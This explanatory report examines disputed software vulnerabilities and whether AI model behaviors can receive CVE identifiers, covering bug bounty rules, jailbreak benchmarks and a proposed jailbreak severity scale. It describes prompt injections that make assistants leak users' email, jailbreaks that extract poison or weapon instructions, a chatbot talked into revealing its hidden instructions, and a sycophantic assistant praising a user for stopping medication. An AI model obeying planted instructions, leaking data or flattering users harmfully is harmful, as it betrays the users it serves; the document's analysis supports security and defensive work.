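The flaw later received the identifier CVE-2025-9491, and 0patch reported that Microsoft had silently patched it, in effect reversing its refusal. 0patch makes its own patches for Windows and thinks its version is safer than Microsoft's, so it has an interest in the comparison. It's hard to say how much harm the earlier refusal caused. The known attacks go back to 2017, about seven years before Microsoft turned down the report, and the totals don't show how many of them an update in late 2024 would have prevented.

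| Windows shortcuts | |
|---|---|
| Who denied the flaw, and why? | Microsoft: low severity, with other defenses already in place |
| Was it recorded? | Not when it became public; later, as CVE-2025-9491 |
| Did tools look for it? | Yes, before it had a CVE identifier |
| Did harm follow? | Spying and data theft had been going on since 2017; the share due to the refusal is unknown |

### curl: a critical flaw that wasn't

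curl is a widely used open-source program for transferring data to and from servers. On July 27, 2019, its security team received a report about a bug in the setting for how long curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. If a user asked for an enormous delay, the number overflowed and curl waited for less time than it should have. According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), the team judged this a "plain bug" with no security impact, fixed it two days later and shipped the fix that September.

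Four years later, on August 22, 2023, someone obtained a CVE record for it. Nobody told the curl project, which found out three days later when Samuel Henrique mentioned the record on its mailing list. By then, NVD had scored the bug 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that many websites were already repeating the score.

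Stenberg tried to get the record rejected. Stenberg (2023) told the mailing list that at first he couldn't tell which organization had assigned the identifier, and that he couldn't find a public way to ask MITRE to reject it. When his request got through, MITRE refused it, added the disputed tag and a note of the competing views, and closed the request. A fixed, harmless bug therefore stayed on the list as a possible vulnerability.

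Stenberg had more success disputing the severity score. NVD follows MITRE on whether an entry is genuine but sets its own severity scores, and it was willing to reconsider three parts of this one. Its method did not reassure Stenberg, who wrote in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that NVD had supported its reasoning with links to Reddit discussions. He called some of them excellent, but as far as he knew, no core curl developer had taken part. NVD eventually lowered the score to 3.3. In the comments under that post, Stenberg welcomed the change but still said this was not a security problem at all.

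His case was strong. The bug made a program wait too briefly when its own user asked for an absurdly long delay, and it is hard to see what an attacker could gain from that. The project also didn't habitually deny flaws. It had documented more than 140 of its own vulnerabilities and normally requested the CVE identifiers itself. Vendors are sometimes right, and always siding with the person who reports a flaw would produce more records like this one.

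A mistaken vulnerability record can also be difficult to withdraw. Even if MITRE had agreed to reject the record, copies might have survived in other databases. Open WebUI, a software project, documents such cases in *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases*. It found that several databases that copy from the CVE List never update their published entries when the CVE Program rejects a record, so security teams continue to see the rejected finding.

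| curl | |
|---|---|
| Who denied the flaw, and why? | The curl project: an ordinary bug with no security impact, fixed in 2019 |
| Was it recorded? | Yes, on August 22, 2023; MITRE later marked it as disputed but refused to reject it |
| Did tools look for it? | Databases and websites repeated the 9.8 score before NVD cut it to 3.3 |
| Did harm follow? | No known attacks; the cost was a false alarm and the maintainer's time |

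### One label for two very different problems

For a while, the Ray and curl records would have looked much alike to a scanner, because both were tagged as disputed and had a severity score of 9.8 (CISA supplied Ray's). But attackers were using the Ray flaw to take over servers, while the curl flaw was a minor bug that curl's developers had already fixed.

OSV used to treat disputed records as withdrawn. That policy would have worked well for the curl record, which described a harmless bug, but it hid a flaw in Ray that attackers were actively exploiting. Ignoring the disputed tag would warn people about Ray but also lead them to spend time on the curl bug. Severity scores don't help much either, at least until someone corrects them, and NVD corrected curl's score because curl's lead developer pushed for it.

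OSV now passes along the record with the label attached, which is roughly what GitLab's customer wanted. Someone still has to read the note and, for Ray, check whether strangers can reach the dashboard. That may take a few minutes, but a team that never sees the record has no reason to check.

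## Can a model's behavior get a CVE number?

The three disputed flaws in Ray, Windows and curl, all ordinary software, ended up on the CVE List. A chatbot's behavior is less likely to get on the list. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and on November 20, 2025, it published its policy for assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in them (OpenAI, 2025). Under this policy, a researcher can't get an identifier for a new ChatGPT jailbreak, and usually can't get one for an ordinary security hole in ChatGPT's servers either.

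### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI excludes what it calls "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Its examples are jailbreaks, hallucinations (falsehoods a model makes up) and policy bypasses, which are presumably other ways of getting a model to do what OpenAI forbids. The exclusion applies wherever the model runs, so even a jailbreak of a downloaded model would be out of scope.

OpenAI seems to accept that these problems are faults of some kind, since it calls them vulnerabilities. It also asks people to report them through other channels, so the exclusion looks more like a decision about where reports should go than a denial that anything is wrong.

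OpenAI also generally won't reserve identifiers for server-side issues, meaning flaws in what runs on its own computers. This excludes many undisputed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's conversations. OpenAI probably leaves these out because it can fix them without customers installing anything. It also excludes misconfigurations, fixes that only add extra protection, and anything that isn't both exploitable and important.

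The rest is mostly conventional security. For example, NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas web browser that gave pages on OpenAI's own sites access to privileged functions. An attacker could have used a separate vulnerability in OpenAI's forum to reach those functions and see a user's browsing history. OpenAI assigned the CVE number to the browser, which users had to update. The forum vulnerability appears only in the description.

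Microsoft has been willing to record flaws in hosted products. In June 2025, it assigned a CVE identifier to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* (2025) explains that an attacker could steal data through an email without the victim doing anything. GCVE's copy of the record (2025) has the CVE Program's tag for products that exist only as hosted services. The same flaw in ChatGPT would probably get no CVE record under OpenAI's policy, although hardly anyone would call leaking a customer's data intended behavior.

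### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program's rules mention AI only once. They say CNAs must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and they list AI and cloud services among the examples.

This makes OpenAI's server-side exclusion look doubtful, but the rules partly allow it. CNAs should assign an identifier to a vulnerability within their scope if it is public or likely to become public. They must not assign one to a vulnerability they plan to keep private, unless it is likely to become public anyway. A company that fixes flaws on its servers without disclosing them can therefore stay mostly within the rules, although it should disclose any that could cause significant harm.

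The technology rule helps even less with jailbreaks. It stops a CNA from refusing a report just because the product is an AI model, but the CNA can still refuse if it sees no security impact.

It can also point to the rule, which the program reworded in August 2026, that getting past an "inherently imperfect" defense normally isn't a vulnerability. Antivirus software, for example, will always miss some viruses, and a CVE record for each miss would be useless. The rule has exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented it.

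Like antivirus software, a model's refusals work most of the time but fail against people who try hard enough. The comparison is inexact because antivirus software looks for attacks on something else, whereas a refusal limits what the product itself will do. Oddly, the exceptions also put a developer whose safeguards stop nothing at greater risk of a CVE record than one whose safeguards often work.

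CNAs may also decide that "sociotechnical and other changes over time" have created new vulnerabilities or new types of them. One example in the rules is the change in attitudes toward protocols that send data unencrypted. Engineers once considered these normal, but the CVE List now includes a record for a product that uses one. Eavesdroppers could always read unencrypted data, so the security problem already existed and people became less willing to accept it. People could in principle come to see flattery as a vulnerability too, but only if it also posed a security problem.

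### Four reports

Suppose that a CNA receives four reports about a hosted AI assistant. In simplified form, it has to answer these questions:

1. Does the behavior have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, making a system less available, or violating a security policy in some other way?
2. If so, is the finding more than a way around an inherently imperfect defense?
3. Can the CNA name an affected product and a type or cause of weakness?
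4. Is a CNA with the right scope willing to assign an identifier?

One report describes a prompt injection. A stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions, and when the user asks the assistant to summarize the inbox, the assistant forwards the user's private messages to the stranger. The security impact is clear because the attacker has gained access to someone else's mail. If the supplier had a filter for malicious emails, it might argue that the attacker merely got past an imperfect defense. That argument calls for judgment, but it is weak because the leak is the harm, with or without a filter. The product and the kind of weakness are easy to name. If the report doesn't get a CVE number, it will probably be because the supplier doesn't assign them to problems on its servers.

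Another report describes a jailbreak that gets the assistant to write instructions for making a poison. The user sees nobody else's data and gains no control over the supplier's computers, so whether the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends on whether "our model won't explain how to make poisons" is a security policy. The rules leave this to the CNA's judgment, though their guidance on physical attacks gives some support for counting such a promise as one. Stealing a phone doesn't reveal a vulnerability in it, but a way around a feature that erases the phone after repeated failed logins should count as one, because the maker included that defense.

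Even if the CNA accepts that refusals are a security policy, the jailbreak may not qualify, because it may only be a way around an imperfect defense. It would have a better chance if it exposed a specific mistake. For example, the assistant might have a separate safety filter that checks only the first message in a conversation, and the researcher might have asked about poison in the second. That mistake would have an obvious fix. OpenAI's policy would still exclude the jailbreak, but if it is public, a Root has to decide whether it is a vulnerability, as it does whenever a CNA announces in advance that it will refuse to assign a CVE number.

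The report about flattery describes the assistant praising a user for stopping prescribed medication. This may be the most harmful of the four behaviors, but it doesn't count as a security flaw, because no attacker gained access and the system stayed available. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but it would be a stretch to call a policy on how to treat users a security policy. The CNA would have a security impact to record if an agreeable help-desk assistant believed a stranger who claimed to own an account and reset the password.

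The last report concerns an assistant that answers a medical question in English but refuses to answer it in Swahili. The refusal probably doesn't count as a loss of availability under the CVE rules, where availability is about whether a system works, although a Swahili speaker could reasonably say that the service is unavailable to them. If the assistant instead refused a dangerous request in English and granted it in Swahili, switching languages would be a jailbreak, and the CNA would have to consider it as one.

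| Report | Security impact? | More than a way around an imperfect defense? | Would the supplier assign an identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection leaks email | Yes | Probably (judgment) | Microsoft did in a similar case; OpenAI generally wouldn't |
| Jailbreak produces banned text | Unclear (judgment) | Usually not (judgment) | OpenAI wouldn't |
| Harmful flattery | No; the report stops here | | |
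| Refusals differ by language | Probably not (some judgment); the report stops here | | |

Disagreement matters much more for the jailbreak report than for the flattery report. People could settle whether the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability by agreeing that refusals are a security policy. But praising someone for stopping their medication wouldn't belong on a list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities even if everyone agreed it was a serious defect.

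### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

Well before OpenAI wrote its policy, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) ran a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning algorithms and trained models received CVE identifiers.

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues against assigning CVEs to models because most of those proposed really concern something else. Some are bugs in the software that loads or serves the model. Others are supply-chain problems, such as tampering with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The rest are statistical behaviors that NVIDIA considers inherent to models, including bias and a tendency to memorize training data.

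NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

NVIDIA's main analogy for jailbreaks is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a website's search box. The database runs the commands as it should, and the mistake is in the website, which should have cleaned up the input. NVIDIA would likewise blame the application for failing to catch the malicious prompt.

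NVIDIA is clearly right about some cases. If opening a model file runs malicious code, the problem is the file format or the program that opens it, and switching to a safer format removes the risk. A CVE number for the model would direct people to the model instead of the format or program at fault.

The analogy is less convincing for prompt injection. Programmers can reliably separate database commands from data, but Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* warns that a language model often cannot tell which instructions are malicious. Under the CVE rules, when products inherit a weakness from something they use, each product that uses it insecurely needs its own identifier if a secure way to use it exists. If no secure way exists, CNAs must assign a single identifier.

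Where the CVE belongs depends partly on whether developers can build safe applications around a model that can't tell which instructions to follow. They may be able to, for instance by preventing an assistant that reads strangers' emails from sending anything out. If that works well enough, NVIDIA's position holds up.

NVIDIA's claim that models behave as designed is harder to accept. NVIDIA writes that a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", but every model does that with every output, so by this standard almost nothing a model produced could count as a failure. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so refusing them is part of the intended function. NVIDIA's description of a vulnerability also omits violations of a security policy, the part of the CVE definition that would best support counting a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

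The point about usefulness is stronger. If every model is vulnerable to some jailbreak, recording that one particular model is vulnerable doesn't help anyone decide what to update. A record would be more useful if a prompt worked on one version and failed on the next. That is easy to document for a downloadable model, since everyone can check which file they have. It's harder for a hosted model that the developer can change without telling anyone.

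NVIDIA also writes that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". But under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available. Fixability matters mainly for deciding how many identifiers to assign, because two flaws that developers could fix independently should have separate ones.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for models that an attacker has poisoned during training. A poisoned image classifier, for example, might work normally until an image contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE because people can track the specific bad weights. In doing so, it concedes that a model's weights can be the vulnerable product. But limiting the exception to deliberate attacks seems strange, since a model that learned the same trigger by accident would be equally easy to track and could be just as dangerous.

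OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update meets several conditions that NVIDIA says most model flaws don't meet, since it was a specific version, it broke a written policy, and OpenAI could roll it back. It would still fail both NVIDIA's test and the CVE Program's because the policy wasn't about security.

### AI flaws already on the list

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. AI agents classified the records, with some proposing answers and others criticizing those answers. The system then matched the attacks on AI to a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency. The approximate numbers below are calculated from Maugeri's percentages.

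| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: traditional flaws in the software and components behind AI | 1.05% | 1,300 |
| Adversarial AI: flaws involving attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records thus concern traditional software flaws. The adversarial count is sensitive to classifier errors. Wrongly flagging one in every 200 ordinary records would add about 630 false ones and make the count nearly twice the true number. Maugeri found more disclosures of this kind from 2024 onward, but some attack types in the taxonomy remained underrepresented. CNAs may have rejected reports of those attacks, or people may never have submitted them.

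Flattery and uneven refusals don't clearly fit either AI category, so the study can be used to estimate roughly how often attacks on AI reach the list, but not how many complaints about behavior are left off it.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of the kinds of mistakes that cause vulnerabilities, gives a narrower count. Its entry CWE-1427 describes products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from telling users' input apart from developers' instructions. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and 29 CVE records cited it by mid-November 2026.

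The list contains more prompt injections than that, because CNAs can file them under other weaknesses. Microsoft's Copilot record, for example, cites an older, more general entry for injection attacks. The Common Weakness Enumeration also warns CNAs that jailbreaks may need a different entry from CWE-1427.

Some of the 29 records describe flaws that resemble conventional software bugs. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response center, lists one in GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task tracker). The record lists the affected versions, so a customer can check whether to upgrade.

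Another record is much closer to a jailbreak. In November 2026, VulnCheck assigned an identifier to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree Solutions. Logged-in users could tell its chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck rated the flaw as medium severity, with a small loss of confidentiality.

So a model's behavior can get a CVE number, even when a user simply talks the model out of following its rules. In this case, it seems to have helped that the assistant revealed a secret. If the same trick had produced a recipe for poison, VulnCheck would have had a harder time naming a security impact.

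### Where the program stood in 2026

The CVE Program has been trying to clarify its position on AI since at least 2024. In August of that year, CNAs of last resort were repeatedly getting the same types of questions about AI, and a working group was collecting examples to define which problems were in scope, according to Board minutes (CVE Program, 2024). In April 2025, the group planned to review a proposal for adding AI tags to CVE records (CVE Program, 2025).

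By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers. It covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads models. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The rules that took effect in August 2026 contain no separate test for model behavior.

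Meanwhile, the CVE program had a more urgent problem: AI could find so many ordinary software bugs. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before that spring.

On July 30, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, and more than 700 people registered. Participants mostly discussed how to check, fix and record the bugs that AI was finding. Prompt attacks and data leakage appear only in a short list of AI-specific risks that some participants mentioned in a survey. The forum produced no clear consensus on broader changes to the program. Participants also complained about reports with no demonstrated security impact, and CNAs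 under pressure from such reports may have little patience for borderline ones about a chatbot's behavior.

A separate pilot, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, also treats AI labs as finders of software bugs. For an initial six months, participating labs can assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models discover, unless the product's supplier is itself a CNA. A rival lab therefore couldn't use the pilot to assign an identifier to a ChatGPT jailbreak. The same would apply to Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

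The pilot could also keep some disputed software flaws off the list. Participants must not assign an identifier when untrusted input can reach a flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or matters little to real-world security. A participating lab that discovered the Ray flaw today might have to leave it off the list, because Anyscale never intended Ray for open networks.

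## Why do most bug bounties exclude jailbreaks, and who measures them instead?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft pay outsiders who find security holes in their AI products, but their main public programs normally exclude jailbreaks. For example, someone who gets ChatGPT to explain how to make a poison can't get a CVE number for the jailbreak from OpenAI, and usually can't get paid for it. Developers and outsiders still test how well models resist jailbreaks, and they publish many of the results.

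### What the companies pay for

Under the criteria for AI bugs that Google set out in 2023, it wouldn't pay people for jailbreaking a chatbot in their own session, but it would pay for a prompt injection that secretly changed a victim's account. In October 2025, Google moved these rewards into a dedicated AI program that pays up to $20,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. However, Google still pays for attacks that change a victim's data or leak it without permission, including attacks that use prompt injection.

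Anthropic limits its public program to infrastructure and code, and asks people to email it about jailbreaks instead. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws that directly affect customers' security. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty also excludes jailbreaks, even though it accepts problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI as saying it doesn't pay for disallowed content because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

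| Program | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Other model behavior | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | In, if it secretly changes a victim's account or affects decisions about victims | Out | Hallucinations out; leaks of sensitive training data in | Content complaints have their own channel |
| Google, October 2025 | Out as a category; in if it changes or leaks a victim's data | Out | Alignment issues out | A bounty is the wrong format for content issues |
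| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | In, if it works at least half the time | Out, except in private programs | Harmful actions by agents in, if the harm is plausible and material | Traditional security fixes don't work on content issues |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Not named | Out, except in private programs | Harmful content and hallucinations out | The program is for infrastructure and code |
| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | In, if it affects the security of someone besides the attacker | Not named; out if they affect only the attacker's session | Content-related issues out | The program is for technical flaws that affect customers' security |

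Most of these rules depend on who gets hurt. A hidden instruction in an email that makes an assistant leak your messages is an attack on you, a customer. If you jailbreak the assistant to get a poison recipe, you get what you asked for, and the person in danger may never have used the product. Programs designed to protect customers and their data don't obviously cover harm to that person.

The companies' criteria also differ from those of the CVE List. VulnCheck assigned a CVE identifier when a monitoring product's chatbot revealed its hidden instructions. Microsoft normally wouldn't pay for a report of that, and Google's 2023 criteria covered it only if the instructions contained something sensitive. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent such leaks, and publishes Claude's instructions itself.

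### The case for leaving jailbreaks out

OpenAI's reason is somewhat persuasive. A programmer can often fix a conventional bug by changing a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits something the model learned throughout training, and blocking one wording leaves many others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

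But developers can fix individual jailbreaks when they want to. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations, and that within weeks it was blocking the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

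The lack of a clean fix is not enough to explain why most bug bounties exclude jailbreaks. Companies pay for reports of ordinary software bugs, though no developer expects to run out of them. They also pay for prompt injections, although the underlying weakness is at least as hard to remove as the one behind jailbreaks, since a model often fails to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

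Companies can also handle a whole class of related bugs without permanently excluding it. Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in its coding tool, Claude Code. In the meantime, it still welcomes reports of these bypasses but warns that it will probably close many as duplicates.

Google's argument focuses more on how reports are used. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) says that the feedback buttons in Google's products capture details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behavior and plan long-term training across the whole model. Collecting reports this way makes sense for common failures, because thousands of transcripts might show that a model is weak on a particular topic or got worse after an update, while a single transcript shows only that a jailbreak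 can work.

A bounty form could collect the same details, though. Microsoft already asks researchers to include the conversation ID. A feedback button also gives a skilled person little reason to spend a week on a difficult jailbreak, so Google may hear mostly about easy ones.

A bounty can produce the kind of data that Google wants. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its classifiers and gave them ten forbidden questions. An attack counted as a success only if the model answered all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Knowing how hard people tried makes the result much more informative than unsolicited transcripts.

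Another worry is that paying for jailbreaks would attract junk reports. OpenAI seems to have had this worry, since its examples of jailbreaks it won't pay for include making a model swear. Google's 2023 criteria similarly excluded getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was already online. The worry is reasonable, because almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something rude, and a person at the company has to read every report. Anthropic already reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI.

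That is a reason to set a minimum severity, as bounties do for other bugs. Microsoft, for example, pays nothing for low-severity flaws. But companies haven't had an agreed way to judge whether most jailbreaks are serious or trivial.

All these arguments are about the format of a bounty, which is a separate question from whether jailbreaks are flaws. Google encourages people to report content problems, and Anthropic (2025) called a universal jailbreak a "vulnerability" when offering money for one. So if a company's bounty excludes jailbreaks, that is only weak evidence that the company thinks nothing is wrong.

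### Half the time

In OpenAI's safety bounty, a prompt injection qualifies only if the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing or sending email) at least 50% of the time and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. If a researcher plants an instruction on a web page and the agent obeys it in three visits out of ten, the report does not qualify.

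A threshold helps staff check reports, because models respond somewhat randomly and a single success could be a fluke. But 50% seems high for judging danger. An attacker who sends a malicious email to 1,000 people and succeeds 5% of the time still gets 50 victims. The Effective Altruism Forum post makes a similar objection, though it notes that the program's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a one-off.

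OpenAI sets no percentage for other potentially harmful actions by agents, but a report must show "plausible and material harm". That would probably include an agent deleting a user's photos while tidying a folder, but not one booking a hotel the user disliked.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks regardless of how often they work. It separately excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which might imply that a bypass with such an impact could qualify. OpenAI may also pay for reports of outputs that reveal its proprietary information about a model's reasoning, so text alone can earn a reward.

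The program doesn't seem to have paid out much. According to the forum post, its page listed six rewarded reports since July 2025, months before the public launch, and an average payment over the latest three months of $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but also suggests that few people know about the program or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects. By contrast, exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's ordinary security program could now earn up to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

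### Jailbreaks that pay

The exception is jailbreaks that could help someone make a mass-casualty weapon. The companies want *universal* jailbreaks, meaning a single technique that works on many harmful requests. Anthropic tested for this by requiring the technique to get answers to a set number of specific questions.

| Date | Developer | What the jailbreak must unlock | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
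| August 2024 | Anthropic | Answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or about cyberattacks | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Answers about CBRN weapons | $25,000 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Answers to a set list of biological questions | $35,000 |
| 2026, before July | OpenAI | Answers to five biological questions, from GPT-5.5 | $25,000 |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI | The same type of biosafety challenge, on GPT-5.6 and, until July 27, GPT-5.5 | $50,000 |

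OpenAI made its latest increase when it turned a temporary biology bounty into an ongoing one (OpenAI, 2026). It may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

Suppose a researcher finds a role-play prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules on any subject. If the researcher demonstrates it with insults, OpenAI's public program won't pay. If the same prompt defeats the biosafety challenge, the private program could pay $50,000, which is 200 times the public program's recent average. The prompt would be just as hard to fix in both cases, so that difficulty can't explain the different treatment. The main difference is that hardly anyone disputes that helping to make a biological weapon is serious.

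The companies had made commitments on this point in their safety frameworks, the policies in which they name dangerous capabilities and say how they will respond. Anthropic's May 2025 bounty tested protections that its framework required for more capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to one version of GPT-5 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Agreement that the harm would be terrible was enough to justify the safeguards, even though its likelihood was uncertain.

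These bounties are also easier to run, so severity is probably only part of the explanation. A fixed list of questions makes success fairly easy to judge, and the companies choose who takes part. Anthropic made its May 2025 program invite-only so it could respond to submissions promptly. OpenAI's participants must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A company could run a similar test on other subjects, but it would first have to decide which answers were bad enough to pay for.

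Because of the secrecy, a jailbreak can also earn a reward without appearing in any public register. This is easy to defend when the jailbreak produces instructions for making weapons, but it means outsiders must rely on the developer's account of what people found.

### What the tests find

Developers don't need a bounty to measure jailbreaks. For its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a test based on StrongREJECT, a published benchmark. It took requests that its models should refuse, inserted known jailbreaks into them, and had automated graders check whether the responses broke its policies. OpenAI reported the share of responses that were *not* unsafe. Subtracting those scores from 100% gives these failure rates:

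| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

The slower model, gpt-5-thinking, did better than its predecessor, o3, in every category. The faster model, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse than GPT-4o in three of the four categories, a result OpenAI described as "close to parity". On requests about nonviolent crime, the fast model failed about 13 times as often as the slow one. Customers choosing between the two might want to know this, but they could not have learned it from CVE records or bounty payments.

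These rates cover only jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about, and real attackers can change their approach when one fails. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) still listed susceptibility to jailbreaks among the persistent weaknesses of advanced models.

In a later outside test, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on the two models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other models then voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks, including nearly all those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. A developer that tested only a fixed list of old jailbreaks could therefore report a very low failure rate for a model that a persistent attacker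 could break.

Newer models seem to be improving. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and others from deliberate attempts to break the model. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to its alignment section that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting, which is also true of jailbreak tests.

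Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This differs from a failure rate, because a model could give way to hundreds of trivial jailbreaks and still pass, or resist nearly every attempt and fail because of one technique.

Outsiders can also get paid for jailbreaks by someone other than the developer, even when the developer's own public bounty excludes them. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

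### How bad is a jailbreak?

Two AI models went offline in June 2026 because of a disagreement over how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company denied it was a real jailbreak.

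Then the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' report. On June 12, it imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic accepted that the Amazon technique worked but disputed that it was dangerous. In its tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had set its safeguards to block some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and it believed the technique had only got requests of this probably harmless kind through. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, agreed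 that its safeguards were very strong.

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a shared standard. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the source of scores like curl's disputed 9.8, but nothing similar existed for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and later published an early version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It has four parts:

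| What assessors consider | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

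Assessors add the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other features. Assessors can raise the final level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious because, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably also have scored at or near zero, based on Anthropic's account of that report.

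Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for judging how much extra harm a jailbreak allows. But a jailbreak can then become less severe without anyone fixing it, because a rival releases a model that does the same thing. If several companies' models share a weakness, each company can point to the others and give its own jailbreak a low score. Someone also has to decide which tools count as available and run the comparison, and in the Amazon case Anthropic did much of that itself.

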